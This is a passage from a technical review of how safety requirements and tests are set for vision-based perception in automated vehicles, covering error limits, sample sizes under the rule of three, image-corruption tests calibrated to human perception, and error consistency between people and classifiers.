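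Standard scores can also rate position errors equally when one is more dangerous than the other. Suppose a detector draws a box of the right size around a 4-metre car but puts it 1 metre too close to the automated vehicle. The box and the car share 3 metres and together cover 5, so the overlap score is 0.6. The score is also 0.6 if the box is 1 metre too far away, but then the planner overestimates the room it has to brake by a metre. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that favours boxes that cover the whole object as seen from the automated vehicle and are no farther away than the object.

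In simulated driving, mean average precision correlated with the collision rate at a strength of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for a combined score that includes Liao and colleagues' measure (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). They designed the score themselves, so its advantage may be smaller in somebody else's simulator. But they also applied the idea behind the measure in training, giving more weight to the near side of each object, which reduced one driving model's collision rate by nearly 30%.

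Other researchers weight the objects themselves. *EPSM* (2025) combines how critical the situation is, measured partly by the time left before a collision, with how severe the collision would be if the detector missed the object. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) considers whether an object is within the distance the car needs to stay safe, whether a collision is likely and how long detection takes. Both metrics depend on a judgement about which objects matter, which can be wrong. For example, if a metric gives no weight to a child on the pavement because she is standing still, it will not penalise a detector for missing her just before she runs into the road.

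### Limits for pedestrians, lane markings and runway signs

Other developers have derived limits for different objects. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or close to it "in their correct position". A developer still has to add numbers. The examples below do so for a pedestrian detector, a lane-marking detector and a runway-sign detector:

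| Detector | Requirement on the vehicle | Limit over several frames | Limits averaged over frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Brake if, and only if, the car is about to hit a pedestrian | At most one miss in five images, in 99% of sequences | Misses at most 7% within 50 m |
| Lane markings | Leave the safe part of the road less than once in 100 million hours | Position error above 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row | Accuracy at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |
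| Runway signs | Miss a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations | At most six misses in 12 images | Misses at most 10% |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a full safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in simulation. A radar detects objects that the car will hit within four seconds, and a camera classifier determines whether each one is a pedestrian. The hazard analysis considers two failures. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can do nothing if it brakes for one who isn't there. SMIRK must therefore also limit false alarms to at most one per 1,000 images within 80 metres. These limits would not carry over to a driverless car, which has no driver to brake when the system misses a pedestrian.

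SMIRK must also identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%. The developers took this threshold from an example in the AMLAS guidance, rather than deriving it from SMIRK's own brakes or speed, and then checked it in simulation. The limit on sequences is more demanding. If a detector missed 7% of images independently, it would miss two or more out of five in about 4% of sequences, four times the permitted share. To meet the limit, its miss rate would have to fall to about 3%. The sequence limit is also more useful because it restricts clusters of misses, which an average can conceal.

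Shahbeigi and colleagues consider a lane-marking detector in a car that keeps itself in its lane at 31 metres per second. Their figures imply 100 frames a second, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres. They assume that errors become more likely as they persist, by a factor of 1.05, and calculate that the detector needs an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then lower the requirement to 0.889 because of other safeguards in the design and the results of validation, which allows about four times as many errors. They leave the full derivations to later work, so readers cannot check the lower figure.

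Their position requirement has a more basic problem with its units. It limits the mean squared error to "0.66 m", but squared errors are in square metres. If the limit is read as 0.66 square metres, it would allow a typical error of √0.66 = 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres from which they derived it. A reviewer could trace this requirement to the vehicle's hazard and still overlook the mistake.

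Aviation has traditionally set numerical limits on failures only for hardware. Pai applies such a limit to a classifier that detects "No Entry" signs, part of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches one. Because the pilots are also watching for the sign, the safety assessment rates a failed warning as minor and allows one per 1,000 flight hours. The assessment divides this limit among the system's components, allowing the sign detector to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

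The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six, so it fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more. Using the same kind of formula as Salay and colleagues, Pai finds that a miss rate of 12.4% per image would exactly meet the target, and sets the limit at 10% to leave a margin. At 10%, the system would miss about one sign in 20,000. An earlier assessment of the same system used a different formula and a threshold of five detections, and arrived at 19%.

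A limit of 10% per image looks lenient for such a strict target, and it is sufficient only if the misses are scattered across signs. If they all fell on the same tenth of the signs, as could happen with the stop-sign detector, the system would fail to warn the pilots in one taxi operation in ten, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai accepts that the images are not independent and argues that developers can use the formula to set requirements but must test on realistic sequences to verify them. This distinction is sensible, but it means that passing the 10% test is weak evidence that the system meets its target. Pai also notes that the analysis leaves out false alarms and misclassified signs, which makes the limits more lenient than they should be.

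To set the number at the top of such a chain for stop signs, Paterson and colleagues suggest comparing the system with a careful and competent human driver. The developer would estimate how many signs such a driver misses in 1,000 miles and divide this by the number of signs along the way. If the result were one in 10,000, that would be the system's limit, and the developer would need evidence that the system meets it.

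### The rule of three

Suppose a developer claims that a car misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters. An encounter here means the whole approach to one person, and a miss means that the car fails to detect that person in time. The developer tests *n* independent encounters and finds no misses. If the true chance of a miss is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual way to set an upper limit with 95% confidence is to find the *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

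(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For a limit of one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. Ten thousand would not be enough, because a car that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 on average has a 37% chance of completing them without a miss.

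A single miss makes the test longer. The developer then needs the chance of zero or one misses to be 5%, which gives *p* ≈ 4.7/*n*, so an error limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 47,000 encounters. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the earlier encounters tested a different version of the software.

Under the same rule, the runway-sign system needs about 15,000 taxi operations without a failure. The lane-keeping car, whose limit is one failure in 100 million hours, needs 300 million hours without a failure, which would take a single car about 34,000 years of continuous driving.

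Developers prefer limits on single frames because they require much less testing. Salay and colleagues used 1,546 frames to support a claim about one approach in 10,000, whereas a direct test would need about 30,000 approaches. The smaller sample relies on the assumption that frames are independent. If that assumption is wrong, the evidence for the claim is much weaker.

### Counting encounters instead of frames

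At ten frames a second, a camera records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes. If each pedestrian stays in view for five seconds, those frames contain only 600 encounters. If the classifier misses none of them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% on its miss rate, which is 50 times higher than one in 10,000.

Even separate encounters may not be independent. If the developer records all 600 pedestrians on the same street on one cloudy afternoon, the test does not measure how the classifier performs in low sun. Recording on another day adds more information than recording for another hour on the same street.

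Pai calculates a sample size with a formula that makes no assumption about the distribution of the images:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and true error rates, and δ limits the chance of exceeding it. Pai takes ε = 0.012, half the distance between 10% and 12.4%, and δ = 0.001, which gives 26,393 images. Halving ε would quadruple the number of images required. The images must also be independent, and 26,393 frames from a few taxi runs would not meet that requirement.

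*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how much it matters when independence is in doubt. Its method combines test results with an assessor's prior beliefs about the software, such as 90% confidence that it meets its design target. It then finds the lowest confidence that the test results would justify under any set of prior beliefs consistent with those the assessor stated.

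When they assumed independence, this guaranteed confidence rose as failure-free results accumulated. When they allowed for some doubt about independence, confidence rose at first and then fell, eventually towards zero. It fell because a very long run without failures can also mean that the car has been driving in persistently easy conditions, which more of the same driving cannot rule out. The ordinary calculation remained a good approximation for longer when the assessor had less doubt about independence.

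Salako and Muhammad also show that the type of failure matters. Suppose an assessor has enough evidence for 95% confidence, and then the software fails once. If the log doesn't record whether the failure was a false positive or a false negative, a moderate number of further successes may restore the assessor's confidence. If it does, the worst-case analysis can require about 1,000 times as many successes, and no number may suffice if the assessor has no evidence that both types of error occur at some minimum rate. Leaving out the type of failure therefore makes the software look better than the full record would.

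### Rare groups and unrepresentative samples

A classifier can also meet an overall limit while handling one group badly. Suppose wheelchair users make up one in 1,000 of the pedestrians a car encounters. A test of 30,000 encounters with no misses would include about 30 wheelchair users, which is only enough to rule out a miss rate above about 10% for them. To show a miss rate below one in 10,000 for wheelchair users from ordinary driving, the developer would need about 30 million encounters. If a group makes up one in 100,000 pedestrians, a detector could miss every member and still have a 74% chance of passing the 30,000-encounter test.

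Developers can record rare groups on purpose, but this easily brings back the independence problem. The SMIRK dataset contains 4,928 simulated pedestrian scenarios, which vary in speed, angle and distance but show only eight different figures, including one child, a boy. The scenarios are good evidence about angles and distances, but they amount to a sample of at most eight for testing whether the detector recognises people who look different. Even if those eight were a random sample of people and the detector recognised them all, this would rule out only failure rates above about 31%.

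A test can also have the wrong mixture of conditions. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 8% at night. If 10% of the test encounters take place at night, the measured miss rate is 1.7%. If the car then does 40% of its driving at night, the real rate is 3.8%. The developer can correct for this by testing each condition separately and weighting the results:

real miss rate = Σ share of encounters in each condition × miss rate in that condition

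Salay and colleagues do this with crowded and ordinary scenes. They suggest taking the shares from sources such as weather records and vehicle sales, and warn that the shares vary by place. Their data came from summer days in Karlsruhe, so the share of crowded scenes may be quite different in another city or in winter.

The correction works only for conditions the developer has thought of. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can fully describe how often each input will occur on the road, so a measured failure rate is only a proxy for the real one. Developers also have to search for edge cases, investigate what causes the errors, and check whether later software catches them. A search for edge cases can find failures that random driving would take years to reach, but it deliberately targets difficult cases, so its failure rate does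 not estimate how often the car will fail in use.

Adding a second, different sensor can also reduce the amount of testing. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* notes that redundancy from conventional components may reduce what developers have to prove about the learned component. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person only once in 10,000 encounters. By the rule of three, each would need only about 300 encounters without a miss, instead of 30,000. But if one encounter in 1,000 involves a person neither sensor can detect, such as someone mostly hidden behind a metal barrier, the system will miss at least one in 1,000. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this, so the developer has to record both together and count how often they miss the same person.

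## Testing image changes that people can see through

Recording enough pedestrians in frost, glare or low light takes a long time, so developers also alter images they already have. A program can add artificial frost to 1,000 street photographs in minutes, and the reference labels still apply because the frost doesn't change which objects are in the scene. The hard part is adding enough frost to make the test difficult, but not so much that nobody could find the pedestrian, because then a miss would not be evidence of a weak classifier.

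In 2022, Boyue Caroline Hu and colleagues proposed in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the machine's either. They turned this rule into two requirements that software can check, and ran an experiment with about 2,000 people to measure how much an image can change before people's decisions are affected. Hawkins's test of a stop-sign detector in haze had no such human limit.

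### Older tests with altered images

Developers already had two ways of testing with altered images. One is metamorphic testing, which checks how a program's answers relate to each other instead of whether each answer is correct. *DeepRoad* (2018) uses the sine function as an example. A tester may not know the sine of some angle, but sin(−*x*) must equal −sin(*x*), so a program that breaks this relation has a bug. *DeepTest* (2017) applied the idea to networks that steer a car from camera images. Nobody can write down the correct steering angle for every altered image, but blurring the picture or adding rain to it should hardly change the angle.

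Metamorphic testing checks that a system's outputs stay consistent when its inputs change, so it needs no labels and also works for sensors whose output people do not normally look at. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) describes a method for lidar that inserts, removes or moves objects in the point cloud and checks that the detector's output stays consistent. But *MarMot* (2023) points out that a system can pass such a check and still behave incorrectly, as would a network that always steers straight ahead.

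The relation must also hold for the altered image, which is not guaranteed when generative AI makes the changes. *DILLEMA* (2025) asked people whether generated driving scenes still contained the same things as the originals. In the cases where the judges agreed, vehicles were always still present, but pedestrians were still present in only 11 of 13 (84.6%). In the other two images, a detector that reported no pedestrian might have been right. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) automated a similar check for the shape of the road. Compared with human judgement, the software wrongly accepted 3% of the generated images and rejected 18% of the valid ones.

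The other established method is the corruption benchmark, a fixed set of damaged images that anyone can use to compare models. The best known is ImageNet-C, which applies noise, blur, weather effects and other damage to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. Researchers have built similar sets for detectors, including one made from Cityscapes street scenes, and *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation* (2026) notes that detectors can perform much worse on them.

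The five strengths are fairly arbitrary. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, tested a detector on 5,000 photographs with 59 kinds of damage drawn from three toolkits. Damage at "level 3" could be barely measurable in one toolkit and severe in another. The steps are uneven even within the ImageNet-C family. For changes to colour saturation, level 3 altered the images less than level 2 did by all three of their measures. A safety case that claims "robust to level 3" therefore needs to state what level 3 looks like and explain why that level is enough.

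### Choosing changes from a hazard checklist

A developer has to decide what to change in an image before deciding how much to change it. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) adapts a procedure that safety engineers use to search complex systems for hazards. The analyst takes each part of the vision process, including the light sources, object, camera and algorithm, and combines its properties with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, for example, "more" light sources lead to an overexposed image, and "no" light sources lead to a sensor that receives only its own electrical noise.

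Nine computer vision experts worked on the list for a year and produced more than 900 entries, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel (2017) ran nine algorithms that estimate distance from a pair of cameras and found that images containing listed hazards tended to be more difficult. This is some evidence that the entries matter for measuring distance, but only indirect evidence that they matter for recognising pedestrians.

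Hu and colleagues used a version of the checklist with 1,470 entries and kept the 954 that concern single images. They then took 50 image changes from two public collections. Of these, 45 matched a hazard on the checklist, and 31 of those 45 could vary continuously in strength. Choosing one change per checklist entry left eight: shifted colour channels (RGB), contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise, which resembles the grain in a photograph taken in the dark. The selection is easy to trace, which would help a reviewer of a safety case, but it leaves most of the 954 hazards untested.

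### Measuring how much an image has changed

The setting on the software is a poor guide to what people see. Brightening a dark photograph reveals objects, whereas the same setting applied to a bright photograph washes them out. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the change in the image itself, using a score called Visual Information Fidelity (VIF). It estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives in the altered version. VIF is 1 if the quality is the same, lower if the change has damaged the image, and above 1 if the change has improved it. The visual change between an original image *x* and its altered version *x*′ is

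Δ*v*(*x*, *x*′) = 1 − VIF(*x*, *x*′)

with two exceptions. Δ*v* is 0 if the change improves the image, and also if a second score indicates that people cannot see the change. A value near 1 means that almost none of the original information is left.

The measure suits changes in noise, blur, brightness and colour, but not changes that move things around in the image, such as rotation. It therefore could not be used to set a limit for a camera knocked out of alignment.

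### The two requirements

The human-tolerated range is the range of Δ*v*, from zero up to some threshold, within which people's answers stay as good as on the original images. Hu and colleagues use two thresholds, *c* (for correctness) and *p* (for prediction), because "as good" can mean as accurate or as consistent.

Correctness preservation requires the classifier to be at least as accurate on altered images within the range as on the originals. If *f* is the classifier and *y* the reference label, then

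P(*f*(*x*′) = *y*, given Δ*v* ≤ *c*) ≥ P(*f*(*x*) = *y*)

Prediction preservation requires the classifier to keep giving the same answer, right or wrong:

P(*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), given Δ*v* ≤ *p*) ≥ P(*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), given Δ*v* ≤ ε)

The right-hand side is the share of answers that survive the smallest changes. Without it, the target would be 100%, which a classifier might not reach even for changes that hardly anyone would notice. These versions are for classification, and a detector would need a different measure of performance.

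A small example from the paper shows how the requirements differ. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classified one of three photographs and two of six versions with altered brightness. Its accuracy was 33% on both sets, so it satisfied correctness preservation. But one of its six answers had changed, while all three answers had stayed the same under the smallest changes, so it failed prediction preservation.

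A classifier that is wrong two times out of three can therefore pass the correctness test, because the test compares the classifier only with itself. A safety case would need a separate requirement for accuracy on undamaged images, just as AMLAS separates performance from robustness. Prediction preservation needs no labels, so a developer can run it on ordinary road recordings, and wrong labels cannot distort the result. It also addresses Burton's example of a network whose answer changes between two frames that look identical to people.

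### Where people start to fail

To find the thresholds, Hu and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a paid-task website. Each participant saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of visual noise, and then said whether the photograph showed a car. The short exposure and the noise limit how long the brain can process the photograph, which is meant to make the comparison with a network fairer. They tested each of the eight changes on 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs, with five people judging each image. This gave 40,000 answers each for the altered and original photographs.

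The analysis sorts the pairs by Δ*v*, divides them into groups, and smooths the results to find the threshold, which is the point at which people do significantly worse than on the originals. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment for four of the changes with CIFAR-10, a collection of very small, blurry pictures.

| Change | ImageNet: correctness | ImageNet: prediction | CIFAR-10: correctness | CIFAR-10: prediction |
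|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RGB | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

People can tolerate large changes to an image, and could still tell cars from other things when frost had pushed Δ*v* to 0.84. But the thresholds range from 0.48 to 0.98 depending on the kind of change, so the same Δ*v* can be harmless for one kind and damaging for another. Becker and colleagues say more generally that image-quality scores describe the strength of a distortion rather than how hard it makes a task. So Δ*v* is usable only with a separate human threshold for each kind of change.

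Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, avoid image-quality scores altogether and grade each distortion by how far people's accuracy falls:

score = (average on distorted images − average on undistorted images) / spread on undistorted images

The averages use accuracy on a transformed scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. People did about as well as on clean images in only seven of 65 combinations of distortion and strength in an existing dataset, so a benchmark of this kind tests mostly outside the range that humans tolerate. Each combination had just four participants, so the study could have missed some small declines. The score describes a whole set of images, but a developer generating new tests needs a value for each image, which Δ*v* provides.

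The contrast thresholds are odd because people's accuracy on ImageNet held up to 0.77 but their answers became less consistent from 0.28, while on CIFAR-10 their consistency held to a higher threshold than their accuracy. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph, so a "changed" human answer is a difference between two groups of people, whereas a changed machine answer comes from one network. This may make the human prediction thresholds less stable. For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86, but its table gives 0.87. A developer would have to find out which figure is right before putting it into a requirement.

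Hu and colleagues checked whether the thresholds depend on the particular photographs by repeating the analysis on two random subsets, each with 60% of the images. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those for the full set. This is only mildly reassuring, since both subsets came from the same experiment and must have overlapped. The frost figures of 0.84 and 0.61 show that the thresholds do not carry over to a different kind of image. This is a serious limit for driving, because the object in a typical ImageNet photograph is large and central, while a pedestrian 60 metres ahead may be a few dozen pixels high. A blur that leaves a large car obvious can make a distant pedestrian invisible, even if Δ*v* for the whole image is the same. A carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own camera and roads, for each category that matters.

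A safety assessment might also need different participants. The crowdworkers had passed tests to show that they understood the task, but they were ordinary people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second on their own screens. Regulators compare automated cars with a competent and careful driver, who can look for longer. Such a driver could probably identify what is in more heavily damaged images, which would make thresholds based on the crowdworkers too lenient on the machine.

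### Failing by half a percentage point

To check a classifier, software draws many random batches of images, alters them within the human-tolerated range, and calculates how far accuracy falls. Hu and colleagues call this fall the reliability distance. A distance of zero or less satisfies the requirement, but the estimate is uncertain, so they ask for 95% confidence:

distance + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0

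For Gaussian noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%. The distance was 0.0045 and the standard deviation 0.0061, so

0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145

which is above zero, and ResNet50 fails. It also fails prediction preservation, where the sum is 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence, but the check is much stricter with machines than with people. It assumes that people are unaffected until there is evidence that they have got worse, but requires evidence that a machine is unaffected. If people are right 95% of the time and their 5,000 answers fall into 20 groups of 250, a group's accuracy before any smoothing would have to drop by about 2.3 percentage points for the statistical test to detect it, whereas ResNet50 failed over a drop of less than half a point.

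With the same standard deviation, ResNet50 would have needed an accuracy of 100.5% on the noisy images to pass. Larger samples would reduce the standard deviation, but a classifier unaffected by noise would still fail about 19 checks in 20 unless it made no errors. The usual solution is to agree beforehand on a small permitted drop in accuracy and require confidence that the true drop is smaller. If the permitted drop were two percentage points, ResNet50 would pass the noise check.

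The sizes of the drops are therefore more informative than the verdicts. On ImageNet, none of the changes lowered any model's accuracy by more than about half a point. On CIFAR-10, the losses ranged from 0.8 to 8 points, and the largest would fail under any sensible margin.

Even a half-point drop in accuracy can matter, though. If a tenth of the test images showed cars, the drop could mean that the classifier missed one more car in every 20, so a safety requirement would do better to use the miss rate.

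The check also averages over the whole range. If a classifier loses 10 points on the most heavily altered tenth of the images and nothing on the rest, its average falls by only one point. A developer could instead compare the classifier's results across groups of images with similar Δ*v*, as Hu and colleagues did to find the human thresholds.

The average also depends on how often each strength of change appears. The check chooses settings uniformly, so severe frost can be as common as light frost. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit every application, since heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) instead generates only changes that fit the operational design domain. Uniform sampling is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but the developer would need to weight each condition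 by its frequency to estimate failures on the road, as with day and night driving.

Prediction preservation revealed a weakness that accuracy had not in one of seven models tested on compressed CIFAR-10 images. The model ranked second both on the standard benchmark and for correctness preservation, but last for keeping its answers the same.

### From "is it a car?" to "where is the car?"

A driving system has to find objects as well as name them. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the method to detectors by splitting the job in two. The detector must first locate an object and then classify what it has located. Precision, the share of reports that are right, splits in the same way:

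precision of detection = precision of location × precision of classification, given the location

If 90% of a detector's boxes are in the right place and 90% of those have the right label, its overall precision is 81%. A detector that meets the requirement for each step also meets the one for detection as a whole, though a detector can meet the overall requirement without meeting both of the others. The human experiment is also split into tasks where people locate objects and tasks where they identify a marked object. The DecompoVision presentation estimates that reusing the results for related tasks can cut the time for experiments by a third.

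The split between location and classification can also show a developer what to fix. Two detectors had the same average precision for people, 0.39. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they met each requirement, one scored 0.77 for location and 0.84 for classification, and the other 0.81 and 0.73. The second might be the better choice for emergency braking, where the system mainly needs to know that something is in the way.

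There is less evidence for object detection than for classification. According to *Human Experiment*, a page from the project, participants saw only two kinds of change, artificial frost and altered brightness. Precision also excludes objects that the detector misses, since they produce no box to mark right or wrong. The developer of a pedestrian detector would need the same analysis for recall.

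### Comparing people and machines over the whole range

A threshold separates the images a machine must handle from those it need not. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares people and networks over the full scale of Δ*v*, from untouched images to complete loss. Its 7,718 participants were also recruited through Mechanical Turk and also saw each image for 200 milliseconds, but this study used 14 kinds of change and had participants choose from 16 categories. The wider choice of categories partly answers the objection that "car or not" is too easy.

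The study plots accuracy against Δ*v* for people and for each network. The average height of a curve is the overall accuracy, and the networks' shortfall is the gap wherever the human curve is higher. This gives an index of how much of human performance a network reproduces:

index = 1 − average human lead / average human accuracy

An index of 1 means the network is at least as good as people at every level of damage. The index is sensibly designed for safety because a network cannot make up for failures on lightly damaged images by outperforming people on images that are almost destroyed.

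For glass blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, a standard ResNet-50 averaged 47% accuracy and had an index of 0.57. These figures imply that people averaged about 82%. After retraining on images generated for the study, the network reached 65% accuracy and an index of 0.77. None of the 21 networks matched human accuracy over the full range of Gaussian noise. The best three were more accurate than people only when Δ*v* exceeded 0.85, when most of the picture was lost.

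ImageNet-C partly hid this gap because its images covered only 33% to 59% of the Δ*v* scale, depending on the kind of change. For Gaussian noise, almost none had a Δ*v* below 0.5. Two networks with nearly the same ImageNet-C score for noise differed when tested across the whole scale.

Shen and colleagues also found a way to reduce the number of human experiments. People's responses were almost identical across four kinds of noise and across five kinds of blur, so a developer can test people on one kind of each and reuse the results for the others. But when the damage was heavy, the networks performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, which most people cannot tell apart. A developer who tests a classifier on only one kind of noise, because the kinds look alike, could miss a weakness.

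### Models from 2025 and 2026

The networks in these studies are now old, and recent models train on vast collections of web images that include many blurred, noisy and badly compressed ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests models on unfamiliar distortions. They invented six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny unrelated pictures, and tested 58 vision models along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen students did the same task in a darkened laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each image and a bonus for doing well.

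The best models matched or beat the best students on most of the distortions, although the students did better on the most severe version of one. The students had more than ten times as long to look as Shen's crowdworkers, but this did not restore the human lead. The distortions are deliberately artificial, however, and some, such as a mosaic of tiny pictures, would not appear on the road. The result makes it more likely that a machine can reach human performance, but it does not show that any particular driving system has done so.

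Models with good average scores can still have strange weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, under 133 image changes of different kinds and strengths. On a general test of visual understanding, severe darkening lowered the main group's scores by 1.6 percentage points on average, while mild glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Resampling or bending the image caused the largest drops, up to 34 points. Turning the image upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 graded changes did at full strength.

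People would presumably rank these changes differently, but Saxena and colleagues graded severity by their own settings rather than by people's answers, so some of the losses may come from changes outside the range that people tolerate. The most harmful changes include the geometric ones, which Δ*v* cannot measure. A classifier could therefore pass every check that Hu's method allows and still be vulnerable to geometric changes.

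*Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports a similar gap in reading. The accuracy of leading vision-language models fell sharply on Chinese idioms and English words that were distorted but still legible to people. On consistency, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* that mild damage sometimes raised a model's accuracy, because unstable wrong answers happened to flip to right ones. That is a success under correctness preservation, but each flip is a failure under prediction preservation, which seems closer to what a safety engineer wants to know.

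*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that four recent object detectors all lost accuracy steadily as the damage to the images increased.

### Artificial frost and real frost

These tests rely on software that imitates damage. Real frost grows on a windscreen in patches and scatters light from headlamps, while the artificial version blends a picture of frost into a photograph. Becker and colleagues warn that a detector that copes with artificial Gaussian blur may still fail when the camera moves or loses focus, even if the pictures look about equally blurred. They also found that imitations of real camera faults made the detector fail abruptly, while the usual noise and blur did not.

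In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), 100 people rated how natural simulated road images looked. The average rating was 3.89, compared with 3.98 for real photographs. Networks trained on the simulated images still needed a small number of real ones to narrow the gap between simulated and real images. A more direct check would be to photograph the same street through a clean lens and a frosted one, and see whether the frosted lens reduces the classifier's accuracy as much as artificial frost does.

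Many models shrink an image before processing it, so test results also depend on whether the software adds blur or noise before or after this step. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) found that shrinking removed most of the blur or noise added to the full-size picture, for three models that work with images 224 or 336 pixels wide. People in an experiment would see the damaged picture, while the model would receive a fairly clean one. If the car always shrinks its camera images in the same way, the advantage is real and the developer can claim it. But the result would not apply to a later version of the software that uses the full image, so the safety case needs to record the image size.

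### Still pictures and moving traffic

When Hu and colleagues cut the hazard checklist down to 954 entries, they removed those that involve time, because a change to a single image cannot represent them. This leaves out much of what makes driving difficult, such as a wiper crossing the view, a low sun flickering between trees, or spray from a lorry hiding a cyclist for a second. People also use motion to recognise things, such as a walker with reflective strips on their arms and legs, so thresholds from still pictures probably underestimate how much damage people can tolerate in a moving scene.

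Testing a classifier on separate images cannot show whether noise makes it miss different pedestrians in each frame, which the tracker can make up for, or the same ones every time. Simulators can test part of this. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) describes software that damages the camera images while a simulated car is driving. In tests on recorded images, the software compares the system's output with either the correct answer or the output for the undamaged image, much like the two preservation requirements. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) describes rain, snow, smoke and glare that stay consistent from one frame to the next, and lets the car's reactions affect later camera images.

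With these tools, the tester still has to choose how strong the rain is. To set it by Hu's rule, researchers would have to show people moving scenes and measure how strong the rain is when they start to miss things. They would also have to decide what counts as a miss, because a driver who notices a cyclist two seconds late has identified the cyclist correctly but may not be able to stop.

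## Comparing a classifier's mistakes with people's

A person and a classifier who each miss ten out of 100 pedestrians are equally accurate, whether or not they miss the same ten. If the classifier misses only people whom a driver would also have missed, its failures are at least familiar. But it could also miss a man standing in the road at noon, and its accuracy alone would not reveal that.

### Error consistency

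Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It shows how far two observers make their mistakes on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Both observers classify the same images, and the analyst records only whether each answer was right. The observed agreement, *c*ₒ, is the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. Two accurate observers will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the analyst also works out the agreement to expect by chance from their accuracies, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

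*c*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa calculated on whether each answer is right or wrong, instead of on the labels themselves. It divides the agreement beyond chance, *c*ₒ − *c*ₑ, by its maximum possible value, 1 − *c*ₑ.

Suppose a driver and a classifier each classify 90 of 100 images correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 81% of the images and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement, *c*ₑ, is 0.82. If they actually agree on 86%, κ is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Each makes ten errors, and three of these are on the same images, whereas one would be expected by chance.

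*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more intuitive meaning. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of results one would have to copy from the other, while answering independently the rest of the time. The classifier in the example behaves as if it copied 22% of its results from the driver.

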